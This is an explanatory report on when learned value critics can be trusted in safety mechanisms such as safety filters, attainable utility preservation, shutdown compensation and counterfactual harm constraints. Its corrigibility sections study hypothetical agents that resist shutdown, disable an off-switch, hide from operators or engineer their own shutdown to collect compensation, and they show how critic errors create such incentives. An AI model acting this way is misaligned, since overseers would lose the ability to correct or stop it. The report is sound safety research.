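# The reliability of learned value functions on imagined and counterfactual states in safety mechanisms

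## Value functions and the states they are asked about

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Many such agents rely on a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards. A neural network that learns this function from experience is usually called a critic. Critics can also predict a cost or a margin of safety, and some safety mechanisms rely on these predictions. Several of these mechanisms need predictions for situations that never occurred, such as the one a model predicts will follow a proposed action, or the one that would have held if the agent had done nothing. The critic outputs a number for these situations too, and this report is about when that number can be trusted.

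### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table to a tray, and a vase stands in between. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the joint angles, the cup's position, and whether the vase is upright. An *action* is one command to the motors. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes partly at random. After every action, the scene moves to a new state and the arm receives a reward, which is 1 when the cup lands on the tray, −5 when the vase breaks, and 0 otherwise. The attempt ends when the cup lands on the tray or the vase breaks.

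Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the sum is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a cup that reaches the tray on the third action yields a return of 0.81.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two value functions. V(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. Both depend on the policy. The same position beside the vase has a high value if the arm's policy will lift the cup over the vase and a low value if it will sweep the arm sideways. From here on, "Q-value" means a critic's prediction of Q(s, a), which may be inaccurate.

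### How a critic learns from its own predictions

A return splits into the first reward and everything after it, and "everything after it" is itself a return, one step later. The Bellman equation states this for averages:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. For the best possible policy, a′ is the action with the highest Q in s′.

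One could train a critic without this equation by running each attempt to its end and recording the return, but this is slow and the returns are noisy. Most methods instead use bootstrapping, in which they take a single step, record the reward, and use the critic's own prediction for the next state to estimate the rest of the return.

A small case shows the arithmetic. The arm is beside the vase, moves right, receives a reward of 0 and arrives next to the tray. The critic currently gives 0.4 for moving right from beside the vase. Next to the tray its highest Q-value is 0.8, for lowering the cup. The training target is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.5 the old prediction moves half of the way to the target:

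0.4 + 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.4) = 0.56

The correct value is 0.9, because lowering the cup one step later earns a reward of 1. The target was also wrong, but it was closer to 0.9 than the prediction was, so the update improved the prediction. If the critic is a table with one entry per state and action, this procedure provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network. Murphy notes that the target changes with the network's weights, so the update is not gradient descent on any fixed measure of error, and training can diverge.

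### A number for every input

In a table of values, the entries for untried actions have never been updated, and one can look up which entries those are. A network keeps no such record. It multiplies and adds its inputs, so any list of numbers of the right length produces an output. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network performs the same operation on unfamiliar input as on familiar input, and so produces a result just as readily.

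A network's predictions outside its training range depend on its architecture. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks to fit x² between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The output of a ReLU network, a common type, consists of straight pieces, and the outermost piece continues indefinitely at the slope it had at the edge of the data. A network of sigmoid units, which saturate, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in language models, predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. All three had fitted the training range almost exactly.

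Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of ReLU networks are nearly linear even just outside the training range, where fitted lines explained more than 99% of the variation every time. They also proved that a simplified two-layer network, in the limit of infinite width, extrapolates correctly when the true function is linear and the data cover every direction from the origin. The value of an arm's position near a vase is not linear, because moving the arm one centimetre can change the return from near 0.9 to −5. If all the data come from the safe side, a network that extrapolates linearly will still predict a return near 0.9 just past the point where the true return drops.

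When networks take high-dimensional inputs, such as camera images, their predictions often drift instead towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found this across eight datasets. The constant is roughly the best single guess for the training data as a whole. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion than one far outside the expected range. That seems right for critics, since a prediction of 0.6 for a scene unlike any in training looks the same as a well-founded 0.6.

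A classifier outputs a confidence with each prediction, but that confidence can be misleading. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident on such distant inputs. An ordinary critic outputs no confidence at all, so any warning that its value estimate is unreliable has to come from additional components.

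### Four kinds of query

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed dataset of past behaviour and cannot try actions itself. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the core task as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened under actions other than the recorded ones. Most of the evidence on unreliable critics comes from this setting. But the cases a critic is asked to evaluate can differ from its training data in several ways, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. For example, if the arm's critic learns from a log in which a careful operator always lifted the cup high over the vase, it has no data on lower paths over the vase.

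When the state and the action are both familiar, the log contains data that bear directly on the prediction. For example, if the cup is in front of the vase and the query is about lifting the cup, it will include many such lifts and their outcomes. The prediction can still be wrong because of noise or faulty targets at later steps.

*A familiar state with an unseen action.* The cup is in the same place, but the query concerns pushing it sideways at table height, which the operator never did. Such queries are constant in offline training, because each target needs a Q-value for the action the *new* policy would take in the next logged state, and that action may differ from the operator's. The choice of action is also biased towards overestimated values, because training tunes the policy to find high Q-values. If the critic wrongly gives a high value to an untried action, the policy will settle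 on that action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

Some unseen actions are harder to value than others, and an action's distance from the data matters as much as the fact that it is missing. For example, a lift one centimetre lower than any in the log is easier to value than a sideways push. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports near-accurate Q-values for unseen actions that lie among the recorded ones or close to them. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The method pulls each of these values towards the values of its recorded neighbours.

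A real state may be missing from the training data, as when someone moves the vase to the left edge of the table, where it never stood in the log. Standard offline training does not cover this case. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the training targets use only next states from the dataset, so they never require a prediction for an out-of-distribution state, though the finished policy may well meet such states in use. The critic's value for the moved vase therefore comes from weights fitted to other scenes. An experimenter could still find the correct value by putting the vase there, running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

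An *imagined state* is one that nobody observed and that a model or an editing procedure produced. It usually comes from a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes world models that learn to predict from images and video, often at internet scale. Many predict a latent state, a compressed list of numbers that represents the scene, instead of pictures. An agent can use the predictions to compare plans before it acts or, as Levine and colleagues describe, to generate synthetic experience for training.

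When the model predicts an ordinary scene well, the critic faces one of the earlier situations with a little added error. A bad prediction may describe a state that cannot exist. The gripper may overlap the vase, or the latent numbers may form a combination that no camera image would ever produce. V(s) is defined by what happens when the world starts in state s, so an impossible state has no true value to compare with the critic's estimate. One can only check whether decisions that rely on the estimate turn out well. Search makes bad predictions more likely to matter, since a planner that compares many imagined futures tends to pick those in which errors inflate the predicted value. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a learned model can make a search "confidently wrong" in this way.

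A counterfactual state, one that would have held had the agent acted otherwise, does not need its own category, because it may be common in the logged data or absent from it. For example, the log may contain many scenes in which the arm stayed still and the vase is upright, but none in which the arm stayed still and the cat knocked over the vase. If a world model has to construct the scene, the model's errors also affect the value estimate.

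### Why acting corrects errors, and where it cannot

In the earlier example, the critic might give 3.0 for swinging the cup sideways when the arm is next to the tray, although nobody has tried this and no attempt can earn more than 1. The update would still use that value. The target for moving right from beside the vase would become 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, and the prediction there would jump from 0.56 to 1.63. An error about an untried action would then have spread to the value of a well-tried one.

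An agent that acts will soon discover this error, because it will choose to swing the cup, the action with the highest Q-value (3.0). The vase breaks, the reward is −5, and the Q-value drops to 3.0 + 0.5 × (−5 − 3.0) = −1. Lowering the cup, at 0.8, then has the higher value. The next time the arm passes the vase, the target is 0.72 again, and the inflated prediction starts to fall.

None of this happens with a fixed log. Each time the learner replays the recorded move from beside the vase, it gets the same target of 2.7. More training on the same data therefore brings the critic closer to the wrong number, with its prediction rising from 1.63 to about 2.17, then 2.43, and on towards 2.7. In a network, updates elsewhere may also shift the 3.0 up or down, but nothing steers it towards −5. According to Bista, online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe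 because it cannot verify its extrapolations.

If the critic instead underestimates a harmless action, giving it a value of −2, a policy that always picks the highest-valued action will avoid it and never correct the error. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) distinguishes exploitation, or acting on the current best estimate, which exposes values that are too high, from exploration, or deliberately trying other actions, which exposes values that are too low. A device that blocks actions with poor safety values therefore prevents the trials that would reveal its false alarms.

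Levine and colleagues show how much a policy can benefit from training data gathered in the states it reaches itself. Suppose a policy learns from correct action labels and errs with probability ε per step on familiar states, over an attempt of H steps. If the labels cover only states that someone else visited, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy may keep making mistakes until the end. If the policy also learns from labels for the states it visits itself, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake. The result concerns policies, but critics are subject to the same mismatch between the states they were trained on and the states they encounter.

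*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) showed that bootstrapping can stop new data from correcting a value function's errors, even when the agent collects data continuously. Its example is a tree of seven states with rewards only at the bottom. Every attempt starts at the top, so the bottom states get the fewest visits, yet the targets for all the states above depend on them. The agent keeps revisiting the upper states and training them towards wrong targets. In a separate test with a small network, where the learner had every possible transition available, the states that the policy visited more often were, for long periods, the ones where the error was growing. The paper also proves that in some problems with 2^H states, the number of training rounds must grow at least as fast as γ^(−H), which is exponential in H.

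Even where the loop works, it covers only states that actually occur. A robot arm that moved cannot observe what would have happened if it had stayed still at that moment. It may later encounter a similar scene and collect data that bears on the critic's prediction, but a scene that exists only in a world model's output never provides such data.

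## Safety mechanisms that ask a critic about states that did not occur

Safety mechanisms differ in which states and actions they need values for and in which errors are harmful. A critic that is too pessimistic makes some mechanisms overcautious and others too permissive.

### Critics that predict failure

The simplest safety critic predicts the probability F(s, a) that the agent will fail at some point if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. This probability satisfies its own version of the Bellman equation:

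F(s, a) = average of [ 1 if s′ is a failure, otherwise F(s′, a′) ]

The mechanism allows an action only if its predicted risk, F(s, a), is at most a threshold ε. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot arm may lift the cup over the vase (predicted risk 0.02) but may not push it sideways (predicted risk 0.6). *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary et al., 2024) describes two systems of this kind. Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL) trains the critic first, then uses it to constrain the policy while the policy learns a new task. Recovery RL also trains a second policy, which takes over when the predicted risk is too high.

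The query concerns the robot's actual state and an action it has not yet taken. In a familiar state, the main worry is an unseen action. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous error, because the arm then makes the push and breaks the vase. Overestimating it only blocks a harmless movement, though such false alarms tend to go uncorrected.

Sue and colleagues' own filter uses a safety score instead of a probability. The score should be positive where the agent can stay safe and negative where failure has become unavoidable, as for a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The agent receives a reward of up to 1 for each safe step and a penalty on entering the unsafe region. A fixed penalty would not reliably separate safe states from unsafe ones, because discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that lies twenty steps ahead counts for only about 1.2, so a state where failure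 is unavoidable could still have a positive score. The filter therefore uses a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which grows with the time step t. It is 10 at the start and about 82 at step 20, and it always outweighs the rewards for the safe steps before it.

The filter keeps the task policy's action if Q(s, a) > ε, and otherwise falls back to the action with the highest Q in that state. With exact values, the right threshold is 0. Since high scores now mean safety, the dangerous error is a score that is too high. Sue and colleagues suggest raising the threshold when the critic is imperfect. A threshold of 2 catches every doomed action whose score is too high by less than 2. But it also triggers the fallback more often, and the fallback can choose an untried action because its score is inflated.

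### Latent safety filters

A second family of filters comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures, and might be the distance to an obstacle. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the safety Bellman equation:

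V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The minimum replaces the sum in an ordinary return, so V(s) is the worst margin the robot will reach if it acts as well as it can. Suppose the arm is moving fast towards the vase, and under the best possible braking its margins will be 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. They sum to 0.6, which looks fine, but the minimum is −0.2, which later positive margins cannot offset, so the state already counts as unsafe although nothing has broken yet.

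Some failures have no convenient distance. Nakamura and colleagues' main example is a robot that picks up an open bag of sweets and must not spill them. Their latent safety filter learns the margin from camera images that carry a label of safe or unsafe. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state z, a classifier supplies ℓ(z), and a world model predicts the next latent state ẑ′ for each action:

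V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of average V(ẑ′) }

In practice, they train the critic on a discounted version, (1 − γ)ℓ(z) plus γ times the right-hand side above, because repeated updates then converge to a single answer.

At run time, the task policy usually stays in control while V(z) is positive, and a fallback policy takes over when V(z) turns negative. This rule tests the current state, which the encoder computes from a real observation. The fallback policy, however, picks the action whose *predicted* next state has the highest value. A filter can also test the state that the world model predicts after the proposed action, and so reject the action before the robot reaches a state with negative value.

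Training relies on imagined states throughout because each target includes the value of a predicted state. Nakamura and colleagues note that a carelessly chosen starting point may not match any observation in the world model's training data. In their simulated driving task, they start every imagined run from a recorded observation and stop it after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the data.

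The dangerous error is a value that is too high. This can happen if the classifier misses a spill, the world model predicts an upright vase where a real one would fall, or the critic misjudges a correctly predicted state. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say that even a perfectly solved equation gives assurance only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier. The average in the formula can also hide a risk. If an action leads to a value of 0.3 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.17 and the action passes. Nakamura and colleagues mention the option of using the worst of several sampled predictions instead.

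### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Both kinds of filter need someone to say what counts as failure. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, is meant for side effects that the designers forgot to mention. The agent receives a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and learns a critic for each. Qᵢ(s, a) predicts how well the agent could achieve goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent pays for any action that changes these prospects:

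Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values for doing nothing.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to have an upright vase, and the true values are 10 for doing nothing and 2 for sweeping the arm sideways, which breaks the vase. The penalty is the difference, 8, or 0.8 after dividing by the value of doing nothing. If the critic overestimates both values by 3, the difference is still 8, but the divisor rises to 13 and the scaled penalty falls to 0.62. If the critic correctly values doing nothing but was not trained on sweeps and predicts 10 for them too, the agent receives no penalty for breaking the vase.

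Errors are dangerous when they bring the two predictions closer together, whether by making a value too high or too low. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses, because an agent that expects shutdown could otherwise improve its prospects by hiding from its operators without penalty. Underestimating the value of such an action would conceal its effect.

Both queries concern the current, real state. Turner and colleagues also considered comparing the world with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted, a counterfactual state that grows more remote with every step. Under that comparison, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then dispose of the vase, to bring the world back to what it would have been. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this incentive.

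Even with exact values, the one-step comparison can understate an action's effect. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing now has a value of γ/(1 − γ), because the Q-value is calculated as if the agent will pursue the goal from the next step on, and so will disable the switch then. The difference is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for γ = 0.996. Turner and colleagues address this by simulating both courses with a model, doing nothing for several steps after the first, and comparing the values at the end. The penalty then depends on imagined states and also on the model's errors.

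### Compensation for shutdown

An agent that expects future reward has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Giving it a fixed reward for shutting down does not solve this in general. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that the agent will give up some reward to stop people from pressing the shutdown button if the fixed reward is too low, and to get the button pressed if it is too high. In the second case, it might behave badly enough to alarm its operators into pressing the button.

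*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) gives a toy example with exactly computed values. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button that changes this to −2. After that, electric cars are its best option. If each electric car earns 2 after the press, the agent does not lobby the public. If each earns 1.5, it diverts production into lobbying for a later press, and if each earns 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier one.

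Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed to compute the balancing payment from the agent's own expected utility. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent's payoff is its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, the payoff is a utility for shutting down properly, U_S, plus a compensation f:

f = average U_N if not pressed − average U_S if pressed

The first term gives the agent what it would have had if left running, and the second removes whatever it would gain from the shutdown itself, so on average the agent receives the same either way. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines the compensating reward for agents that act over many steps as the value of continuing under the old reward minus the value of continuing under the new one, both taken just after the change.

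In a learning agent, a critic would have to supply these values. It would mainly have to estimate the value of a counterfactual state in which, at the moment of shutdown, no one has pressed the button and the agent is still running. This state may closely resemble states in the data. But people tend to press such a button when something has gone wrong, and if they press it every time, the data contain no examples of what happens when the agent keeps running after something goes wrong.

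All these proposals assume exact expected values. The following analysis of critic errors is this report's own. Suppose the true value of continuing to run is 10 and the shutdown term is exact.

- If the critic predicts 12, the agent receives 12 when shut down and 10 when left running, so it gains 2 by being shut down.
- If the critic predicts 8, the agent gains 2 by avoiding shutdown.

Both errors are dangerous. The agent's gain from shutdown is the error in the first term minus the error in the second, so equal errors cancel. In the case of 12, an action that raises the chance of shutdown by ten percentage points brings an average gain of 0.2, and the agent will take it if it loses less than that by doing so. Soares and colleagues note that an approximate payment may be good enough while manipulation is hard, but must come closer to the exact value as manipulation gets easier. The critic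 therefore needs to be more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

Errors that vary from state to state make this worse. If the critic overestimates value by 2 in ordinary states and by 50 in an unusual one, the agent's best plan may be to reach the unusual state and get itself shut down there. World models create a similar incentive, and Holtman's remedy is to penalize any outcome the model predicts with high uncertainty.

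The agent has an incentive to exploit the gap only if its own estimate of the value of continuing to run differs from the estimate used to set the compensatory reward. If it plans with the same critic, it expects 12 in both cases and has nothing to gain. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true world model, and say that the methods must otherwise use the agent's own estimate. This helps as long as the two estimates change together. If a separate critic stayed fixed while the agent learned from experience that continuing to run yields 10, the incentive would return.

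Some learning algorithms need no separate compensation for interruptions. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article, summarises work by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people sometimes interrupt. An ordinary Q-learning agent computes its targets from the best next action, even if an interruption forces a different one, so it does not learn that the state before an interruption is bad. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually follows and can learn to avoid such states. The Q-learner's compensation is in effect its own predicted value for the action it would have taken, which is never tested in a state where people always interrupt it.

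### Whether exact values would be enough

Soares and colleagues argue that compensation can fail even if every value is right. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little extra time. An agent with the compensation above will not spend even the smallest amount of extra time on this. Shutdown is much worse under U_S if the machines keep running, but the compensation subtracts the expected U_S, so the compensation rises by exactly the amount that the agent loses.

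Holtman replies that this conclusion results partly from how Soares and colleagues model the agent. They place its reward function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent never has a reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the modelled world. The agent then judges any successor by its current reward function, and does worse by that standard if the successor acts on a materially different one. It therefore has a reason to preserve the function, including the part about shutdown. Holtman proves that the resulting agent, with some additions, meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in a large class of worlds, though not in hostile ones, where something may bribe the agent or damage its reward function.

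The proof does not cover every incentive. If pressing or disabling the button happens to increase car production, the compensation does not cancel that motive, and Holtman says designers must make such actions disadvantageous to the agent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had raised much the same problem. An agent might find another use for the hardware of its shutdown button, and would then bypass the button for even a trivial benefit. Carey adds that if the agent is kept exactly indifferent, its choice will often be undefined. Holtman's reply therefore answers the objection about successors better than this one.

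Another objection is that the formula rewards the agent for arranging which situations count as "not pressed", even when all its estimates are correct. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a device that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the value of being left running is 10, and the compensation on tails is also 10. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent would build the device.

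Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse Taylor's variant, causal indifference, which evaluates each plan twice, once with the shutdown instruction imposed and once with it withheld, regardless of what the agent did beforehand. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the instruction, and it has a reason to build machines that obey the instruction. It still has no reason to keep its human overseer properly informed, and the guarantee assumes that the overseer will notice when shutdown is needed. The variant would also give a critic harder states to evaluate, because imposing the instruction creates combinations, such as a shutdown order in the middle of flawless work, that may be rare in logs of real operation.

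*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the balancing term with five separate utilities, weighted so that deferring to people outranks the task. One of the five is a version of AUP. For learned utilities in a single-step setting, the paper proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. The learning error in this bound is the largest error over *all* possible histories, including those that never appear in the data. The proof therefore gives a sufficient level of accuracy, but does not establish whether a learned function reaches it where it has no data.

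### Harm compared with a default policy

The last mechanism also uses counterfactual outcomes, here to decide how much blame an agent deserves. Many methods in safe reinforcement learning raise the penalty for breaking a safety constraint until the agent stops breaking it. If some violations are unavoidable, as when a vehicle starts in a skid, the penalty grows without limit and training becomes unstable. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, therefore penalise only violations that a safe default policy, such as braking, would have avoided.

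Let g(s) measure the violation in state s, with positive numbers for unsafe states. Let G be the largest discounted g that a policy meets from some state onwards, and let [x]₊ mean x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The harm in state s is

H(s) = average of [ G(learner) − [ average G(default) ]₊ ]₊

Training requires the largest discounted harm over an attempt to be zero on average. If the learner's worst violation is 5 and braking would have led to 3, the harm is 2. If braking would have led to 6, the harm is 0. If braking would have been safe, the inner bracket is 0 and the harm is the full 5. A learner that stays safe has a harm of 0, even if braking would have been safer still.

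The outer average runs over chance events, such as how slippery the road is, and the default policy faces the same or similar events as the learner. Suppose dry and icy roads are equally likely. The learner's violation is 0 on dry roads and 4 on ice, while the default policy's is 2 on both. Vaskov and colleagues' simpler constraint compares the two averages, and it is satisfied because both are 2. The harm formula gives 0 on dry roads and 2 on ice, for an average of 1.

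To find the default policy's outcome, the method starts from a state the learner really visited and simulates N steps of the default policy from there. At each simulated state s̃ it combines the simulation with the default policy's critic:

V̂(s̃) = max { g(s̃), γ [ λ V̂(s̃′) + (1 − λ) V(s̃′) ] }

Here V is the critic's prediction, V̂ is the combined estimate, and s̃′ is the next simulated state. A λ near 1 gives more weight to the simulation, but the critic always supplies the estimate for everything after the last step. The critic therefore evaluates counterfactual states, in which the vehicle braked when it actually did not. Vaskov and colleagues assume access to the simulator itself and to its random events, whereas a learned world model would add its own errors.

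The dangerous error is overestimating the violation that the default policy would cause. If braking would have been safe but the critic predicts a violation of 5, the formula assigns no harm to a learner that causes a violation of 5, so training will not discourage it. An underestimate penalizes the learner for damage it could not have prevented.

The effect of pessimism therefore depends on the mechanism. In a filter, a critic that assumes the worst about unfamiliar situations errs on the side of safety but causes needless interventions. In the shutdown formula, the same pessimism about continuing to run produces the case where the critic estimates 8 instead of 10 and the agent resists shutdown. In the harm constraint, pessimism about the default policy leads to underestimating the harm the learner does.

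| Mechanism | Query | Kind of query | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure critic (SQRL, Recovery RL) | Risk of the proposed action in the current state | Real state, possibly an unseen action | Risk too low |
| Latent safety filter | Safety value of the current latent state and of predicted next states | Real state at the switch; imagined states in training, in the fallback policy and in one-step-ahead tests | Safety value too high |
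| AUP | Value of acting and of doing nothing, for each auxiliary goal | Real state, possibly an unseen action; imagined states if a model simulates delayed effects | Any error that shrinks the difference between the two values |
| Compensation for shutdown | Value of running on from the moment of shutdown | Counterfactual state | Too high: the agent gains by being shut down. Too low: it gains by avoiding shutdown |
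| Counterfactual harm constraint | Violation that the default policy would have led to | Counterfactual states from a simulation | Default policy's violation too high |

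## Errors on unseen actions in experiments with fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning, like a failure critic or the basic form of AUP, depends on value estimates for untried actions in real states. Most of its experiments run in simulators, so researchers can check the critic's predictions against what happens. The experiments that established extrapolation error appeared between 2019 and 2021, and later work has refined the explanation more than it has changed the finding.

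### Three datasets from a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues worked with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, and with a standard algorithm called DDPG. DDPG trains two networks together. The critic learns Q-values by bootstrapping, and a policy network shifts its action in each state in whichever direction raises the critic's prediction. One DDPG agent, the behavioural agent, controlled the robot and collected data. A second agent started from its own random weights and learned with the same algorithm, but only from the data. The experiment had three versions, each with about a million steps of data:

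- *Final buffer.* The behavioural agent added large random disturbances to its actions throughout its training, which produced a varied dataset. The offline agent then learned from the whole record.
- *Concurrent.* Both agents trained at the same time and from the same growing record.
- *Imitation.* A fully trained agent supplied expert demonstrations.

The offline agent did much worse than the behavioural agent in all three versions. The concurrent version is the most informative, because both agents were trained with the same algorithm on the same data, yet the offline agent fell far behind in every trial. The difference was that the data recorded the consequences of the behavioural agent's choices but not the offline agent's. In the imitation version, the offline agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. Expert data contain few examples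 of bad actions, so they provide little evidence against a high value estimate for one.

Fujimoto and colleagues estimated the true values by taking 100 state-action pairs from the data, running the simulator from each to the end of the attempt under the current policy, and computing the discounted return. The offline agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged in all three versions, while those of the behavioural agent in the concurrent version stayed stable. This check covers only states in the data. The offline agent's poor scores are less clear evidence, because an agent that takes unusual actions soon reaches unusual states, and the scores do not separate errors on unusual actions from errors on unusual states.

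DDPG learned two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions. In such small problems, random behaviour covers most of the states and actions whose values the critic must learn.

### Where the errors come from and why they run upwards

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes. The simplest is absent data. If the dataset contains nothing similar to a sideways push, the critic's value for that push may be wrong by any amount.

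Another source of error is model bias, which arises because training uses the frequencies of recorded outcomes in place of the true probabilities. Suppose a nudge breaks a vase one time in five and the log contains three nudges. About half of such logs will show no breakage, and a critic trained on one of them will learn that nudges are harmless.

The remaining cause, training mismatch, can occur even with plenty of data. Training weights each recorded action by how often it appears. If the log has 990 high lifts and 10 low ones, the network mostly fits the high lifts, and its values for low lifts may be poor. This is a serious problem if the new policy always lifts low.

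None of these causes by itself makes overestimates more likely than underestimates. The upward bias comes from choosing the action with the highest prediction. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 12 in three cases out of four and 8 in the other, so it averages 11. If the estimates are 0 or 20 instead, the higher one averages 15. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show more generally that the overestimate grows with the spread of the errors and is positive even when the errors average zero, provided they are not too strongly correlated. The spread is largest for actions with little data, so choosing the highest prediction tends to select those actions.

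Fakoor and colleagues note that adding the same amount to all the Q-values in a state does not change the choice of action, so they penalise only actions whose predicted value exceeds that of the recorded action. But a uniform overestimate does matter for a safety filter, which compares a score with a fixed threshold. If every score is too high by 2, the filter lets dangerous actions through, even though the agent's ranking of actions stays the same.

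The problem can also occur without a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, left and right. Going right in A leads to B and earns 1, the only reward available. Going left in B leads back to A. The best plan is to alternate between these two moves, and the dataset contains one example of each. Their learner estimates an action's value in a new state by averaging its values in the recorded states where it was taken. Since each action was recorded only once, it gets the same value in both states. For a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going right is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and going left is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. Both values are correct for the recorded state-action pairs, but because right has the higher value everywhere, the agent also goes right in B, where it earns nothing.

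### How one bad value reaches the others

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied how such errors build up. They trained a common algorithm, soft actor-critic, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The resulting policy earned negative returns, while its critic predicted very large positive ones. More data did not close the gap, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause.

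They attribute the gap to bootstrapping, which carries errors about unrecorded actions, such as the inflated value for swinging the cup sideways, into the values of recorded ones. The discount factor shrinks the inherited error at each step back, but the network adds its own error when it fits the target.

A small grid world shows how these errors spread. The agent has to travel from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the policy that collected the data heads for the bottom-right, with a little random exploration. When the learner could use any action in its targets, large errors spread from rarely visited parts of the grid into frequently visited ones. When it could use only the data-collecting policy, the errors spread much less, but the learned values favored a poor route. Allowing any action with reasonable support in the data kept most of the error out of the frequently visited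 parts, with little loss in the quality of the route.

Both papers propose a method based on their diagnosis. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative network on the log to propose ten actions for the current state that resemble recorded ones. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, and BCQ takes the action with the highest value estimate from the critic. BCQ was the only method in the comparison that matched or beat the behavioural agent in every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. When the researchers allowed larger adjustments on expert data, performance fell and the values became less stable. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, since the error grew as the policy was allowed to move further from the recorded actions.

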